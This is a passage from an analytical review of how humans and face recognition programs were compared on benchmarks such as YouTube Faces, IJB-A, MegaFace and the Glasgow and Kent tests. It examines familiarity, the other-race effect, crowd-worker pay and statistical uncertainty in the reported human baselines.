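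## YouTube Faces and IJB-A: crowd workers in the United States and India

None of the benchmark studies described so far recorded which faces the viewers knew. Giving the same test to people in two countries is an indirect way to look for an effect of familiarity, since an actor or politician well known in one may be a stranger in the other. Two studies used Mechanical Turk workers from the United States and India. The first found that the Americans were more accurate, while the second averaged the two groups' answers together.

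### Videos of public figures

In *Unconstrained face recognition*, Best-Rowden, Bisht and colleagues (2014) published the first human scores on YouTube Faces, a collection of short video clips. People did better than programs, especially when the clips contained contextual cues besides the face, and combining the crowd workers' judgements with a commercial program's gave even better results. The American workers were more accurate than the Indian ones, "possibly due to their familiarity with the faces of the public figures". The abstract gives no figures for this difference.

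*The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) omitted the "possibly" and summarised the study as finding that people beat computers on videos because of extra cues, including familiarity with celebrities.

The Americans probably did know more of the faces. *Face Recognition in Unconstrained Videos with Matched Background Similarity* describes how Wolf, Hassner and Maoz built the collection in 2011. They searched YouTube for the 5,749 names in Labeled Faces in the Wild, which came from photographs on Yahoo News, an American site. They downloaded the top six results for each name and got videos of 3,345 people. Software then discarded clips without a steadily visible face, and the researchers checked the identities by hand. This left 3,425 clips of 1,595 people, averaging about seven and a half seconds. Many obscure people must have dropped out because YouTube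 had no usable video of them, so the typical person in the clips is probably better known than the typical person in the photographs.

The standard YouTube Faces test has 2,500 match pairs and 2,500 mismatch pairs, drawn at random. Only 1,004 people have more than one clip, and their clips can form 3,024 match pairs. More than half of these (1,632) come from the 226 people with four or more clips. A worker who knew only those 226 people would therefore know the person in roughly half of the test's match pairs.

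Some of the labels were wrong, as in the older photograph collection. According to Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues, the 2014 study found errors through the workers' answers, and Tel Aviv University's *YouTube Faces* page now offers a corrected list of pairs. If the Americans recognised more people, the wrong labels would have lowered their scores more than the Indian workers' scores, so their true lead would be slightly larger than the measured one.

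### What else differed between the workers

Even if the Americans knew more of the faces, that may not be why they scored higher. The best-studied alternative explanation is the other-race effect, in which people match and recognise faces of their own racial group better than faces of other groups. Blanton, Allen and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy*, note that researchers have observed it in people since the 1970s. They also describe a similar pattern in face recognition programs, with those developed in Western countries doing better on Western faces and those developed in East Asia doing better on East Asian faces.

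The usual explanation is that both people and programs get better at telling apart the kinds of faces they are most often exposed to. This is a sort of familiarity with a type of face rather than with a particular person. It should help an American match two pictures of a white stranger, whereas knowing George W. Bush only helps with pictures of him.

The effect could have favoured the Americans if more of the people in YouTube Faces looked like them than like the Indian workers, which seems likely for a collection based on American news. Country is only a rough guide to race, since American workers are a mixed group. But the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, a July 2026 summary of a study with 4,000 participants, reports that the viewer's race and the race of the face both strongly influence accuracy.

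The two kinds of familiarity can be hard to separate even when only one person judges the faces. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), one researcher spent 200 hours checking whether pictures found by searching the web for a person's name showed that person. The paper warns that this researcher, who lives in Europe, may have made more mistakes on Asian faces. Living in Europe affects both which types of face someone sees every day and which well-known people they have heard of, and either could cause such mistakes.

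Language, equipment and effort may also have differed. A worker reading instructions in a second language might misunderstand the rating scale, and a small screen or slow connection would make a short, blurry clip harder to judge. There is no evidence that either happened in 2014, but both problems are common in online studies and would lower scores on every kind of face.

Effort is harder to predict. According to *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation*, a review of research on crowd work, one survey found that Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of Indian workers and 12% of American ones. People who depend on the money might take more care, so that nobody rejects their work, or they might hurry in order to finish more tasks. The two groups may also respond differently to the same offer. In one experiment in *The motivating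 effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, people in India and the United States rated images, and some could earn an extra cent for every 20. The researchers concluded that money has a bigger advantage over psychological incentives in Western cultures. (They recruited the Indians on Mechanical Turk and the Americans on another site, so that comparison has a similar problem.)

### How to separate the explanations

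Adding public figures who are better known in India would improve the comparison. If the Indian workers then did better on the Indian faces, slow connections or lack of effort could not explain the whole difference. *Pose-Selective Max Pooling for Measuring Similarity* (2016) mentions one possible source, a database with videos of 100 Indian film actors, though match pairs would need at least two clips of each actor.

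This would still not separate familiarity from the other-race effect, because Indian film stars are familiar to Indian workers and also belong to the group whose faces those workers see most. The test would also need faces of strangers from both countries. The table shows which workers would do better on each kind of face if only one explanation were true. It assumes that the American faces, famous or not, mostly resemble the American workers.

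| If the only cause were | American public figures | Indian public figures | American strangers | Indian strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the person | Americans | Indians | No difference | No difference |
| The other-race effect | Americans | Indians | Americans | Indians |
| Language, screens or effort | Americans | Americans | Americans | Americans |

Real results would probably reflect both familiarity and other causes. Suppose the American workers led by 8 percentage points on American public figures and by 3 on American strangers. Familiarity cannot explain the 3-point lead, so about 5 of the 8 points could be attributed to it. This only works if the two sets of pairs are otherwise about equally hard and neither group's scores are close to perfect, since that would leave little room for a difference.

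A more direct method is to ask the workers whom they knew, preferably after the test, as Searston and Carragher did. For each pair, researchers could then compare workers from the same country who did and did not know the person. Both groups would have seen the same pictures, and national differences in language or equipment would mostly not affect the comparison. People who follow the news closely might also be more careful workers, but their scores on faces they didn't know would show this.

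In laboratory tests, psychologists have shown viewers from different countries the faces of celebrities from each of those countries, as Ali and Chien did with their sorting task. Crowd studies on the engineers' benchmarks could have used the same design.

### IJB-A: ten workers for each comparison

IJB-A (IARPA Janus Benchmark A) contains 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, funded it. Klare, Klein and colleagues, who describe it in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (2015), wanted a harder test than Labeled Faces in the Wild or YouTube Faces. Those collections contain only faces that a standard detector could find, and the detector worked best on people roughly facing the camera. For IJB-A, workers marked the faces by hand, so the set includes faces turned far to the side, partly hidden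 or badly lit.

The researchers chose people by name before looking for pictures. Their example is Shinzo Abe, then the prime minister of Japan. They deliberately chose people from around the world, with 149 from Europe, 135 from North America, 89 from Asia and 127 from elsewhere. A person is likely to be a public figure if the researchers could find at least five images and a video of them by name, but workers in the United States or India would not necessarily know them.

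Blanton and colleagues tested people on this collection in 2016. They made 976 match comparisons, two for each of 488 people, and about 10,000 mismatch comparisons. Each mismatch comparison paired two people of the same sex who were within two steps of each other on a five-step scale of skin tone. This ruled out the easiest pairs, but someone with the lightest tone could still appear beside someone in the middle of the scale, and the researchers did not look for people who resembled each other.

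Workers saw one to six images of each person. Five workers in the United States and five in India rated every comparison on a five-point scale, from certain that the images showed the same person to certain that they showed different people. The researchers averaged the answers, so the result is again a crowd score. They dropped a comparison if most workers said that one of the faces was not visible. Workers often chose this option for faces that were visible but blurry, so the rule may have removed some of the hardest comparisons.

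The paper's ROC curves show that the workers did much better than both programs at every false accept rate. The paper gives no overall figure for the crowd's accuracy. The curves go down to a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000, which here amounts to only about ten comparisons.

The programs were PittPatt 5 and a neural network that scored 93.56% on Labeled Faces in the Wild at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000. Baidu's program had already accepted 97.38% of match pairs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the workers did not beat the best program of the time. The result would not hold today either. Ahmed Abbasi, who led the 2026 study of 4,000 people, says top programs are now as good as the best human experts.

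The design was well suited to repeating the 2014 comparison between countries. Workers from both countries answered every comparison, so researchers could have scored the Americans and the Indians on the same faces. They also had a geographic origin for each of the 500 people, so they could have checked whether the American workers did better, relative to the Indian workers, on North Americans than on Asians. They had up to 270 match comparisons for the North Americans and 178 for the Asians. A gap between the workers that appeared only for some regions would have been evidence against language, screens and effort as explanations. It would not have separated familiarity from the other-race effect, and "Asia" includes Japan as well as India, so the 89 Asians are a poor stand-in for people well known in India.

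Blanton and colleagues split the human scores by the sex of the people shown, the number of images, the pose, the setting and which part of the face was covered, but published no results by the workers' country. Workers found men slightly easier to match than women and had the most trouble when something hid the nose or mouth. Blanton and colleagues discuss the other-race effect at some length, but to look for a similar bias they compared male and female faces.

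The researchers also report no measure of how familiar the workers were with the faces. This is a little surprising, since they point out that some earlier comparisons of people and programs used only unfamiliar faces. One of them, Anil Jain, had also worked on the 2014 study that suggested familiarity as an explanation. The workers could have outperformed the programs partly because they recognized public figures.

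### How removing low scorers raises a baseline

Blanton and colleagues threw out all answers from workers who were right 60% of the time or less. This left 414 workers and 96.8% of the data. To justify the cut-off, they treated the workers' scores as the left half of a bell curve centred on 100%. On that curve, a score of 60% is 2.47 standard deviations below the centre, which they considered an outlier.

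It makes sense to remove workers who click at random, but an honest worker can also get a low score by being bad at the task. Ordinary people's scores on the Glasgow test ranged from 62% to 100%, and a human baseline should include the low ones. Other workers may have misunderstood the question. The first option on the scale was "Certain", which a hurried reader could take to mean "certain of my answer" instead of "certain that they are the same person".

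Removing low scorers can raise the average even if everyone is equally good. Suppose every worker has a 70% chance of getting each pair right, and each judges 20 pairs. About 23% of them will score 60% or less through bad luck. If the researchers discard these workers, the rest will average about 74%, although their chance of getting a pair right is still 70%.

Luck mattered much less in the 2016 study, where the remaining workers gave more than 250 answers each on average. The researchers removed only 3.2% of the answers. Even if all of those had been wrong, removing them would have raised the share of correct answers by only about 3 percentage points, and averaging ten workers would have reduced the effect of careless answers. The exclusions are unlikely to explain the workers' large lead over the programs.

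Excluding workers who scored 60% or less was not neutral, however, because only about 9% of the comparisons were matches. A worker who answered "Definitely Not" every time would have been right about 91% of the time and stayed in. To score 60% or less, a worker had to accept at least a third of the mismatches. The rule therefore removed people who said "same" too readily but kept those who said "different" too readily. The shortage of matches also makes the workers' individual scores look better than they are. A worker could score above 90% without looking at the pictures, yet Blanton and colleagues took the many scores above that level as a sign that the task was easy for people. The ROC curve is better evidence because it keeps matches and mismatches separate.

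(The description of the scale contains a slip. The text gives 1 as "same" and 5 as "different", but the scoring rule counts 4 and 5 as correct for match comparisons. If the researchers had really scored the answers that way, they would have removed their best workers.)

Researchers can check for carelessness without using the test scores. In *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017), workers helped clean up a collection by viewing 50 images at a time and picking out any that did not show a given person. The researchers had planted five images of someone else on each screen, and counted only the votes of workers who did well on these. White and colleagues used pairs of identical photographs for the same purpose. Such checks need to be easy enough that an attentive person who is bad at matching faces would still pass.

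Excluding people by their test scores is a particular problem for a study of familiarity. If knowing the faces helps, workers who know few of them will tend to score lower and be removed more often, so the remaining workers will know more of the faces than the original group did. The rule could also hide part of the difference between countries by removing more people from the lower-scoring one. Blanton and colleagues do not report how many of the 414 workers lived in each country, or how many they removed from each.

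## MegaFace, 2015: more famous against less famous celebrities

In 2015, a University of Washington benchmark study deliberately varied fame, comparing how well people matched very famous faces and less famous ones. People did slightly better on the very famous faces, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Even if it is real, the effect of knowing a face could be much larger than this difference suggests.

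Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues were building MegaFace, a benchmark meant to be much harder than Labeled Faces in the Wild. They collected about a million photographs of some 690,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr to serve as the strangers whom a program must not confuse with the person it is looking for. For the people to be found, they used other collections, including FaceScrub, which has about 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. An early version of their paper, from May 2015, also included a test of people.

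### Pairs first, then triples

The researchers ranked celebrities by the number of Google image results for each name, then took the 50 most popular and the 50 least popular. They paired one photograph of each celebrity, the probe, with 99 other photographs of the same celebrity to make match pairs, and with photographs of 10,000 strangers from Flickr to make mismatch pairs. The test had about a million pairs in total.

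In the first round, three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each of these pairs "same" or "not same", for one cent per ten pairs. Each pair got between zero and three votes for "same", so these scores again come from a crowd, though a small one.

Identification tests whether the right person ranks first, and votes are too coarse to show that. If a photograph of the celebrity and 15 of the strangers all get two votes, they tie. In the second round, workers therefore saw three photographs at a time and were paid seven cents per ten triples. Three workers again judged each triple. Their answers determined how many strangers ranked above and below each photograph of the celebrity, but not how the strangers ranked against each other.

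The workers must have seen only a small fraction of the possible triples. Comparing every match photograph with every stranger would have taken 99 million triples and cost about $2 million, but the researchers report a total cost of $10,000. The first-round votes presumably settled most of the comparisons.

The researchers also checked their method by repeating the 2009 test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with ten workers judging each of the 6,000 pairs. The crowd scored 95.76% (about 254 errors), compared with the 97.53% (about 148 errors) that Kumar and colleagues had reported for cropped faces. The researchers suspected that their score was lower because they asked a yes-or-no question, while the 2009 workers rated their confidence. This is plausible, because averaged ratings give more weight to people who are sure. But the test also used different workers six years later, so the question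 may not explain the whole drop.

DeepFace's 97.35% was just below the 2009 crowd's score but well above the crowd's score in this repeat. The human baseline moved by almost two percentage points between the two tests, so it cannot support claims about differences of a fraction of a point.

### A small lead for the more famous

| Measure | 50 most popular | 50 least popular | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
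| True accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.002 | 43.6% | 39.4% | 4.2 |
| True accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.05 | 78.2% | 74.7% | 3.5 |
| Right person in first place (identification) | 25.1% | 22.7% | 2.4 |

A false accept rate of 0.002 allows an average of 20 false accepts among each celebrity's 10,000 strangers, and a rate of 0.05 allows 500. At the 0.05 rate, the scores correspond to about 87% and 85% correct on a test with equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. Both are well below the 95.76% from the same research group's repeat of the 2009 test. Two differences may partly explain the gap: averaging three answers helps less than averaging ten, and photographs of the same person vary a lot in FaceScrub.

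People's identification scores are also low compared with those of machines. In the benchmark's first public challenge, later in 2015, the best program ranked the right celebrity first 73.3% of the time, even with a million strangers in the gallery. The celebrities and photographs were different from those in the human study, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

All three gaps favour the more popular celebrities, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same 100 people and the same 100 probes. If the popular group happened to contain faces that are easy to match, that would affect all three measures.

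### Fifty people, not 4,950 pairs

Each group has 50 × 99 = 4,950 match pairs. If these were independent, like 4,950 tosses of a coin, the standard error of the 4.2-point gap would be about 1 point:

√(0.436 × 0.564 / 4,950 + 0.394 × 0.606 / 4,950) ≈ 0.010

The gap would then be more than four standard errors wide, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 45,000 studies.

But the pairs are not independent, because all 99 match pairs for one celebrity share a face and a single probe. If the probe shows an actor in heavy make-up or with his head turned away, all 99 pairs will be harder to match. The MegaFace paper reports that workers did worse when the two heads pointed in different directions.

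Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the correct calculation for this kind of test. When everyone has the same number of photographs, the standard error of the error rate on match pairs depends on how much that rate varies from person to person, and on the number of people:

standard error = standard deviation between people / √(number of people)

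Adding more photographs of the same 50 people makes each person's rate more precise, but it doesn't make the 50 people more representative of celebrities. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two equally accurate programs on 50 people with five images each. Some common methods, including one that treated the comparisons as independent, gave results that could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that one program was worse.

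Suppose that celebrities' true accept rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they would if, for example, they were spread evenly between about 7% and 76%. The standard error is then 20 / √50, or 2.8 points, for each group and 4.0 points for the gap between two groups. Chance variation within each person's 99 pairs raises the latter slightly, to 4.1. The 4.2-point gap is therefore about one standard error, and two groups with no real difference would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +12 points.

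The 20 points are an assumption, and the conclusion depends on it:

| Standard deviation between people, in points | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

By the usual standard of about two standard errors, the gap is convincing only if people differ by less than 10 points or so.

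Laboratory tests suggest the true spread is larger than that. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *The Kent Face Matching Test*, paired student ID photographs with portraits taken at least three months later. Sixty students averaged 66% accuracy on these pairs. Accuracy varied so much between pairs that most students judged some of the match pairs to be different people. In *Understanding face matching*, the same two psychologists asked 71 students to judge such pairs and rate how alike the two photographs looked. Rated likeness correlated with accuracy at 0.73 in one set of match pairs and 0.88 in another. A probe that doesn't look much like the celebrity's other pictures would therefore lower accuracy on most of that celebrity's pairs.

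These results are for single pairs, which vary more than averages over 99 pairs, so they don't prove that the MegaFace figure was 20. The researchers could have found the actual figure from their own data by calculating a true accept rate for each of the 100 celebrities.

The mismatch pairs add some uncertainty that the 4.1 points don't include. At the strict setting, each group's threshold depends on about 1,000 false accepts, and a few probes with very ordinary-looking faces could account for many of them. Replacing those probes would change the threshold, and therefore the whole group's true accept rate.

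With a 20-point spread, a study would need about 370 celebrities in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of 4.2 points. FaceScrub has only 530 celebrities in total. Using several probes for each celebrity would help by reducing the effect of an unlucky photograph, but some faces would still be easier to match than others.

### From popularity to familiarity

Even if the gap is real, it is between more and less popular celebrities, not between faces the workers knew and faces they didn't. The number of search results measures how much material the web has about a name, which can include pictures of other people with the same name. It also reflects popularity in countries where none of the workers live. An actor in a daily soap opera might have few results but be instantly recognisable to a worker who watches the programme.

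Viewers also differ a great deal in whom they know, so a single popularity ranking cannot be accurate for all of them. In one experiment in *Avatars with faces of real people*, viewers knew an average of 39.5 of the 120 people shown, with a range of 22 to 61.

Everyone in the less popular group was famous enough to be in a collection of celebrity photographs, so many workers must have known some of them. Some workers also would not have known everyone in the popular group. For both reasons, the gap between the groups is smaller than the gap between known and unknown faces would be.

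Simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose that knowing a face raises the true accept rate by the same number of points for everyone, and that the two groups are otherwise equally hard. Then

effect of knowing the face = gap between groups / difference in the share of faces known

If the workers knew 70% of the popular group and 40% of the less popular group, the effect of knowing a face would be 4.2 / 0.30, or 14 points. The true accept rate would be about 34% for faces they didn't know and 48% for faces they did. These shares, like the others in the table, are invented, and changing them changes the estimated effect a lot.

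| Share known, more popular group | Share known, less popular group | Implied effect of knowing the face, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5 |
| 70% | 40% | 14 |
| 60% | 50% | 42 |

The published result therefore fits either a small effect or a very large one. Studies have measured how many celebrities people recognise, but that number depends on the celebrities and the viewers, so only the MegaFace workers could have reported what shares of these celebrities they recognised.

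Dividing by 0.30 magnifies both the gap and its uncertainty, so the confidence interval of −4 to +12 points becomes about −13 to +41 points for the effect of knowing a face. With these shares and a 20-point spread between people, the study is compatible with no effect and with one that raises the true accept rate of unknown faces to nearly double or more.

The assumption that the groups were otherwise equally hard is also doubtful. Very famous people may have more professional portraits, which are sharp and well lit. Their match pairs would then be easier even for someone who had never seen them before, which would exaggerate the effect of familiarity. But a star with a forty-year career may have photographs from every decade of it, and these are harder to match, which would hide the effect. Testing viewers who knew none of the celebrities could have revealed such differences, because any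 gap in their scores would have to come from the faces and photographs. Laboratory studies avoid much of the problem by recording how familiar the faces are to each viewer.

### One cent for ten pairs

MegaFace workers earned so little per pair that they had a strong incentive to hurry. The students who took the Kent test spent about five seconds on each pair they got right. At that speed, a MegaFace worker would judge some 700 pairs an hour and earn about 70 cents. To earn $5 an hour, the worker would have to judge 5,000 pairs, which is more than one per second.

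Pay can affect accuracy on this task. *Motivational Incentives Improve Unfamiliar Face Matching Accuracy* (Moore and Johnston, 2013) found that viewers with an incentive rejected more mismatch pairs and were no less accurate on match pairs. They also took longer and leaned more towards answering "different". The MegaFace workers might therefore have made fewer false accepts if they had been paid more, which would have raised their true accept rates at a fixed false accept rate.

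The low pay is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it doesn't show whether the gap between the groups is too large or too small. Workers who click at random do equally badly on famous and obscure faces, which shrinks any difference. But a hurried worker may still recognise a film star at a glance while giving up on a face that needs careful comparison, which would widen the gap.

The rarity of matches may also have affected the scores. The 99 match pairs and 10,000 mismatch pairs for each celebrity would make matches about 1% of the total, but the researchers added extra match pairs, so the workers saw a somewhat higher share. In experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, viewers tended to miss mismatch pairs when these were rare, especially if the photographs were taken further apart in time. Here matches were rare,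 so workers might have fallen into the habit of answering "not same". Both groups of celebrities had the same mixture of pairs, so this alone would not produce a gap between them.

### The later versions of the paper

The researchers left the human study out of the published paper. They had already dropped it from the December 2015 version, which presents the results of the public challenge for programs instead. In the 2016 conference version, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues again report no human scores of their own and mention only other groups' tests of people, such as the one by Best-Rowden and colleagues on photographs and YouTube videos. They do not explain the omission in either version, so it is unclear whether they doubted the human results or needed the space.

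## Tests that use only strangers' faces

Psychologists usually avoid the problem of fame by photographing volunteers. Average scores still vary widely, because the tests differ in their photographs and in how the researchers picked the pairs.

### People and programs under changed lighting

O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans*, compared students with seven face recognition programs. Each pair had one photograph taken in controlled light, like a passport picture, and one taken in a less controlled setting, such as a corridor. The collection allowed 128 million pairs, so the researchers used an older, simpler program to pick a few hundred. They called a match pair difficult if this program rated the two pictures as much less alike than the average for one person (by two standard deviations), and a mismatch pair difficult if it rated them as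 more alike than the average for two people by the same margin. They chose easy pairs in the opposite way. Everyone in the pictures was white, and both people in a mismatch pair were of the same sex, so viewers could not use race or sex to tell them apart.

The students rated each pair on a five-point scale from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are not the same". Some had unlimited time, others two seconds or half a second. Students did as well with two seconds as with unlimited time, but clearly worse with half a second. The researchers compared the programs with the 49 students who had two seconds. Three of the seven programs beat the students on difficult pairs, and six beat them on easy pairs. The paper shows these results as ROC curves and gives no overall percentage for people.

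These programs were weak by later standards. On the full collection, they accepted a median of 42% of same-person pairs when set to wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs. They could still beat the students because people also find it hard to match strangers' faces in different lighting.

O'Toole and colleagues cautioned in 2007 that matching unknown people "may not show human face recognition skills at their best". That caution did not clearly apply when Kumar and colleagues used the same procedure with photographs of public figures. Lu and Tang's phrase "previously unfamiliar" closely resembles O'Toole and colleagues' wording, which makes it more likely that Lu and Tang had laboratory tests like theirs in mind.

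### The Glasgow and Kent tests

The Glasgow Face Matching Test, which White and colleagues used to study crowds, comes close to ideal conditions. To make it, Burton, White and McNeill (*The Glasgow Face Matching Test*, 2010) photographed volunteers at a university from the front with neutral expressions, first with a digital camera and about 15 minutes later with a video camera. They removed the background and clothing and converted the pictures to greyscale. For each mismatch pair, they matched a person with one of the most similar-looking others in the collection, using results from an earlier experiment in which people had sorted the faces by likeness.

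The 300 viewers averaged 89.9% correct, accepting 92% of match pairs and rejecting 88% of mismatch pairs. Half of them made at least 13 mistakes in 168 pairs, although they had no time limit and the photos were taken too close together for anyone to have aged or changed their hair.

Burton and colleagues also made a short version from the 20 match pairs and 20 mismatch pairs that had caused the most errors. A new group of 194 people averaged 81.3% on it, nearly nine points below the first group's average on the full test. The drop must come mostly from the choice of pairs, because the cameras and the 15-minute interval were the same, and although the new viewers were somewhat younger, age had made no difference in the first group.

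The Kent Face Matching Test is harder still. The 60 students who averaged 66% on it averaged 80% on the short Glasgow test, and only three did worse on the Glasgow test than on the Kent test. *Body Language Influences on Facial Identification at Passport Control* reports that another group of viewers also scored lower on the Kent test than on the Glasgow test.

Since the same people took both tests, the 14-point gap must come from the pictures. The two photographs in a Kent match pair were taken months apart (8.8 on average across the whole collection). The student ID photographs are also smaller than the portraits and vary in pose, expression and camera, so time alone does not explain the gap. Fysh and Bindemann also chose the mismatch pairs differently, by looking for people with similar hair colour, face shape and eyebrows.

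The viewers and the people in the photographs came from the same university, and the researchers do not mention asking whether anyone recognised a fellow student. A few viewers may have, but the average score was 66%, so this cannot have happened often.

A longer version of the test has 200 match pairs and only 20 mismatch pairs, to imitate passport control. Fifty other students, who knew that mismatches would be rarer, judged 78% of match pairs and 64% of mismatch pairs correctly. Their accuracy on mismatch pairs fell from 74% in the first quarter of the test to 57% in the last, while their accuracy on match pairs rose from 71% to 82%. Their d' hardly changed, so they had drifted towards answering "same" rather than become worse at telling faces apart. The paper gives overall accuracy as 70%, which is roughly the average of the two rates, but about 77% of all answers were correct because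 ten in every eleven pairs were matches.

### Students, examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at this task than the average student. Forensic facial examiners are formally trained and use slow, systematic methods to compare faces for criminal cases. Facial reviewers are trained to make quicker comparisons, which can give police a lead. Super-recognisers have no such training but are unusually good at recognising faces.

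Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave the same 20 pairs to all three groups, and to fingerprint examiners and students. The photographs showed volunteers at the University of Notre Dame and were taken indoors and outdoors over one academic year. The researchers selected difficult pairs in several rounds. They started with pairs that had been difficult for face recognition programs from 2006, favoured those that even good student viewers had misjudged, and then considered which ones forensic examiners had found hard when given only 30 seconds. In the final test, 12 pairs showed the same person and 8 showed different people.

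The paper gives each group's median area under the ROC curve. The students' 0.68 is easily mistaken for 68% of answers correct, and Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, quote it as an accuracy of 68%. If the bell-curve model holds, an area can be converted into a percentage:

d' = √2 × z(0.68) ≈ 0.66

A viewer with this d' and no bias is right about 63% of the time, which is the share of a standard normal curve's area that lies below d'/2, or 0.33. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for everyone.

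| Judge | Number tested | Area under the ROC curve | Approximate % correct, half match pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 63 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 69 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 75 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 79 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 85 |
| Program from 2015 | 1 | 0.68 | 63 |
| Program from 2016 | 1 | 0.76 | 69 |
| First program from 2017 | 1 | 0.85 | 77 |
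| Second program from 2017 | 1 | 0.96 | 89 |

In two years, the programs went from doing as well as the typical student to doing slightly better than the typical examiner. The differences between the three groups of face specialists were not statistically significant, and each group had at least one member who scored below the students' median.

The students took the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use image software. The students may therefore have scored lower partly because they had less time, fewer tools and less motivation. Fingerprint examiners, who have no special training in faces, also beat the students. Extra time alone did not help the students in the 2007 experiment, but they had no tools and less reason to care about the answer.

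Phillips and colleagues also averaged the ratings of randomly chosen students. Groups of ten students reached a median area of 0.88, or about 80% correct by the same conversion, compared with 63% for one student. Ten students together were still less accurate than one typical examiner.

Pooling can also reduce accuracy. In *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025), Phillips, Jeckeln and others used another test of 84 pairs and found that averaging two judges' ratings helps most when the judges are about equally good. Adding a person's ratings to a program's could usually improve the program's score if the person's area was no more than 0.092 below the program's, but usually lowered it if the person was much weaker.

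Other studies confirm that super-recognisers do well with strangers' faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a difficult face-matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole rating scale, whereas super-recognisers mostly chose answers near the ends, where confidence was highest.

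Researchers often use the tests described here to identify super-recognisers. *Face masks and fake masks* required super-recognisers to get all 40 pairs of the short Glasgow test right, which fewer than 5% of people do, and at least 33 of the 40 Kent pairs. They also had to pass a face memory test.

### A test with Black and White faces

Jeckeln and colleagues made a test with equal numbers of Black and White faces to measure the other-race effect in both experts and untrained people. Merino and colleagues describe it as having ten match pairs and ten mismatch pairs. The 105 untrained viewers who judged them were about half Black and half White, and the medians for the two groups ranged from 56% to 64%. These figures may be areas under the ROC curve rather than percentages correct, which would correspond to about 54% to 60% correct.

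According to *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023), two recent programs made no mistakes on the test. The viewers also took an older test and scored much like untrained people in earlier research, so their low scores on the newer test were due to hard pairs, not an unusually weak group.

The comparison may be a little unfair to people, however. The researchers used the viewers' test both to screen the pairs and to provide the human scores. If they kept pairs because these viewers got them wrong, and then scored the same answers, the scores are too low, because some of the mistakes would have been chance errors that a new group would not repeat.

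### Mismatches that fool commercial programs

In 2026, Edakoth and colleagues used mismatch pairs that four commercial programs had wrongly judged to show the same person. The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and front-facing, so poor image quality could not explain errors by people or programs.

The researchers used 2,290 photographs of 2,087 people, making about nine million pairs. For each program, they found the thresholds at which it would accept one mismatch pair in 1,000, in 10,000, in 100,000 and in a million. These four thresholds mark off three bands of mistakes. In the strictest band, the two people are so alike that the program would accept them as the same person even when set to accept only one mismatch pair in 100,000.

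The researchers took three of the highest-scoring mismatch pairs from each band, usually the top three. They added three match pairs that the program had only narrowly accepted, for a total of 12 pairs per program. About 200 of the 801 reviewers judged each set, without learning what the program had decided.

| Share of mismatch pairs the program would accept | Reviewers' false accept rate | d' | c |
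|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The middle false accept rate is worked back from d' and c.) The true accept rate was 67%, and since the match pairs were the same for every band, it applies to all three rows. The first d' can be checked from the two rates:

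d' = z(0.67) − z(0.085) ≈ 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81

With a false accept rate of 21%, the same sum gives 1.25, which agrees with the published 1.24 apart from rounding. Reviewers thus still caught about four in five of the programs' mistakes in the strictest band, but they missed more than twice as many as in the least strict band. (The paper's discussion section states that detection fell by more than half. The miss rate more than doubled, while detection fell from 91.5% to 79%.)

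Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as reviewers becoming less inclined to answer "different" on the hardest pairs. But the pairs came in random order, and reviewers could not tell which band a pair belonged to. A simpler explanation is that they kept the same cut-off throughout. When mismatch pairs look more like match pairs, the midpoint between the two bell curves moves towards the match pairs. Since c measures the distance between the cut-off and this midpoint, it falls even if the cut-off stays the same.

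Using nine mismatch pairs and three match pairs raises percent correct, and may also encourage the answer "different". Reviewers were right about 82% of the time, but the same accuracy on each kind of pair would give about 77% if there were equal numbers of both. Counting "I am not sure" as "different" also raises percent correct, because an undecided reviewer is marked right on every mismatch pair and wrong on every match pair.

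The 67% also comes from only six different match pairs, because the four sets shared some of them, though hundreds of people judged each pair. The published 95% confidence interval for the first d', 1.72 to 1.91, is so narrow that it presumably reflects variation between reviewers and not between pairs. Six other pairs could have given a noticeably different result.

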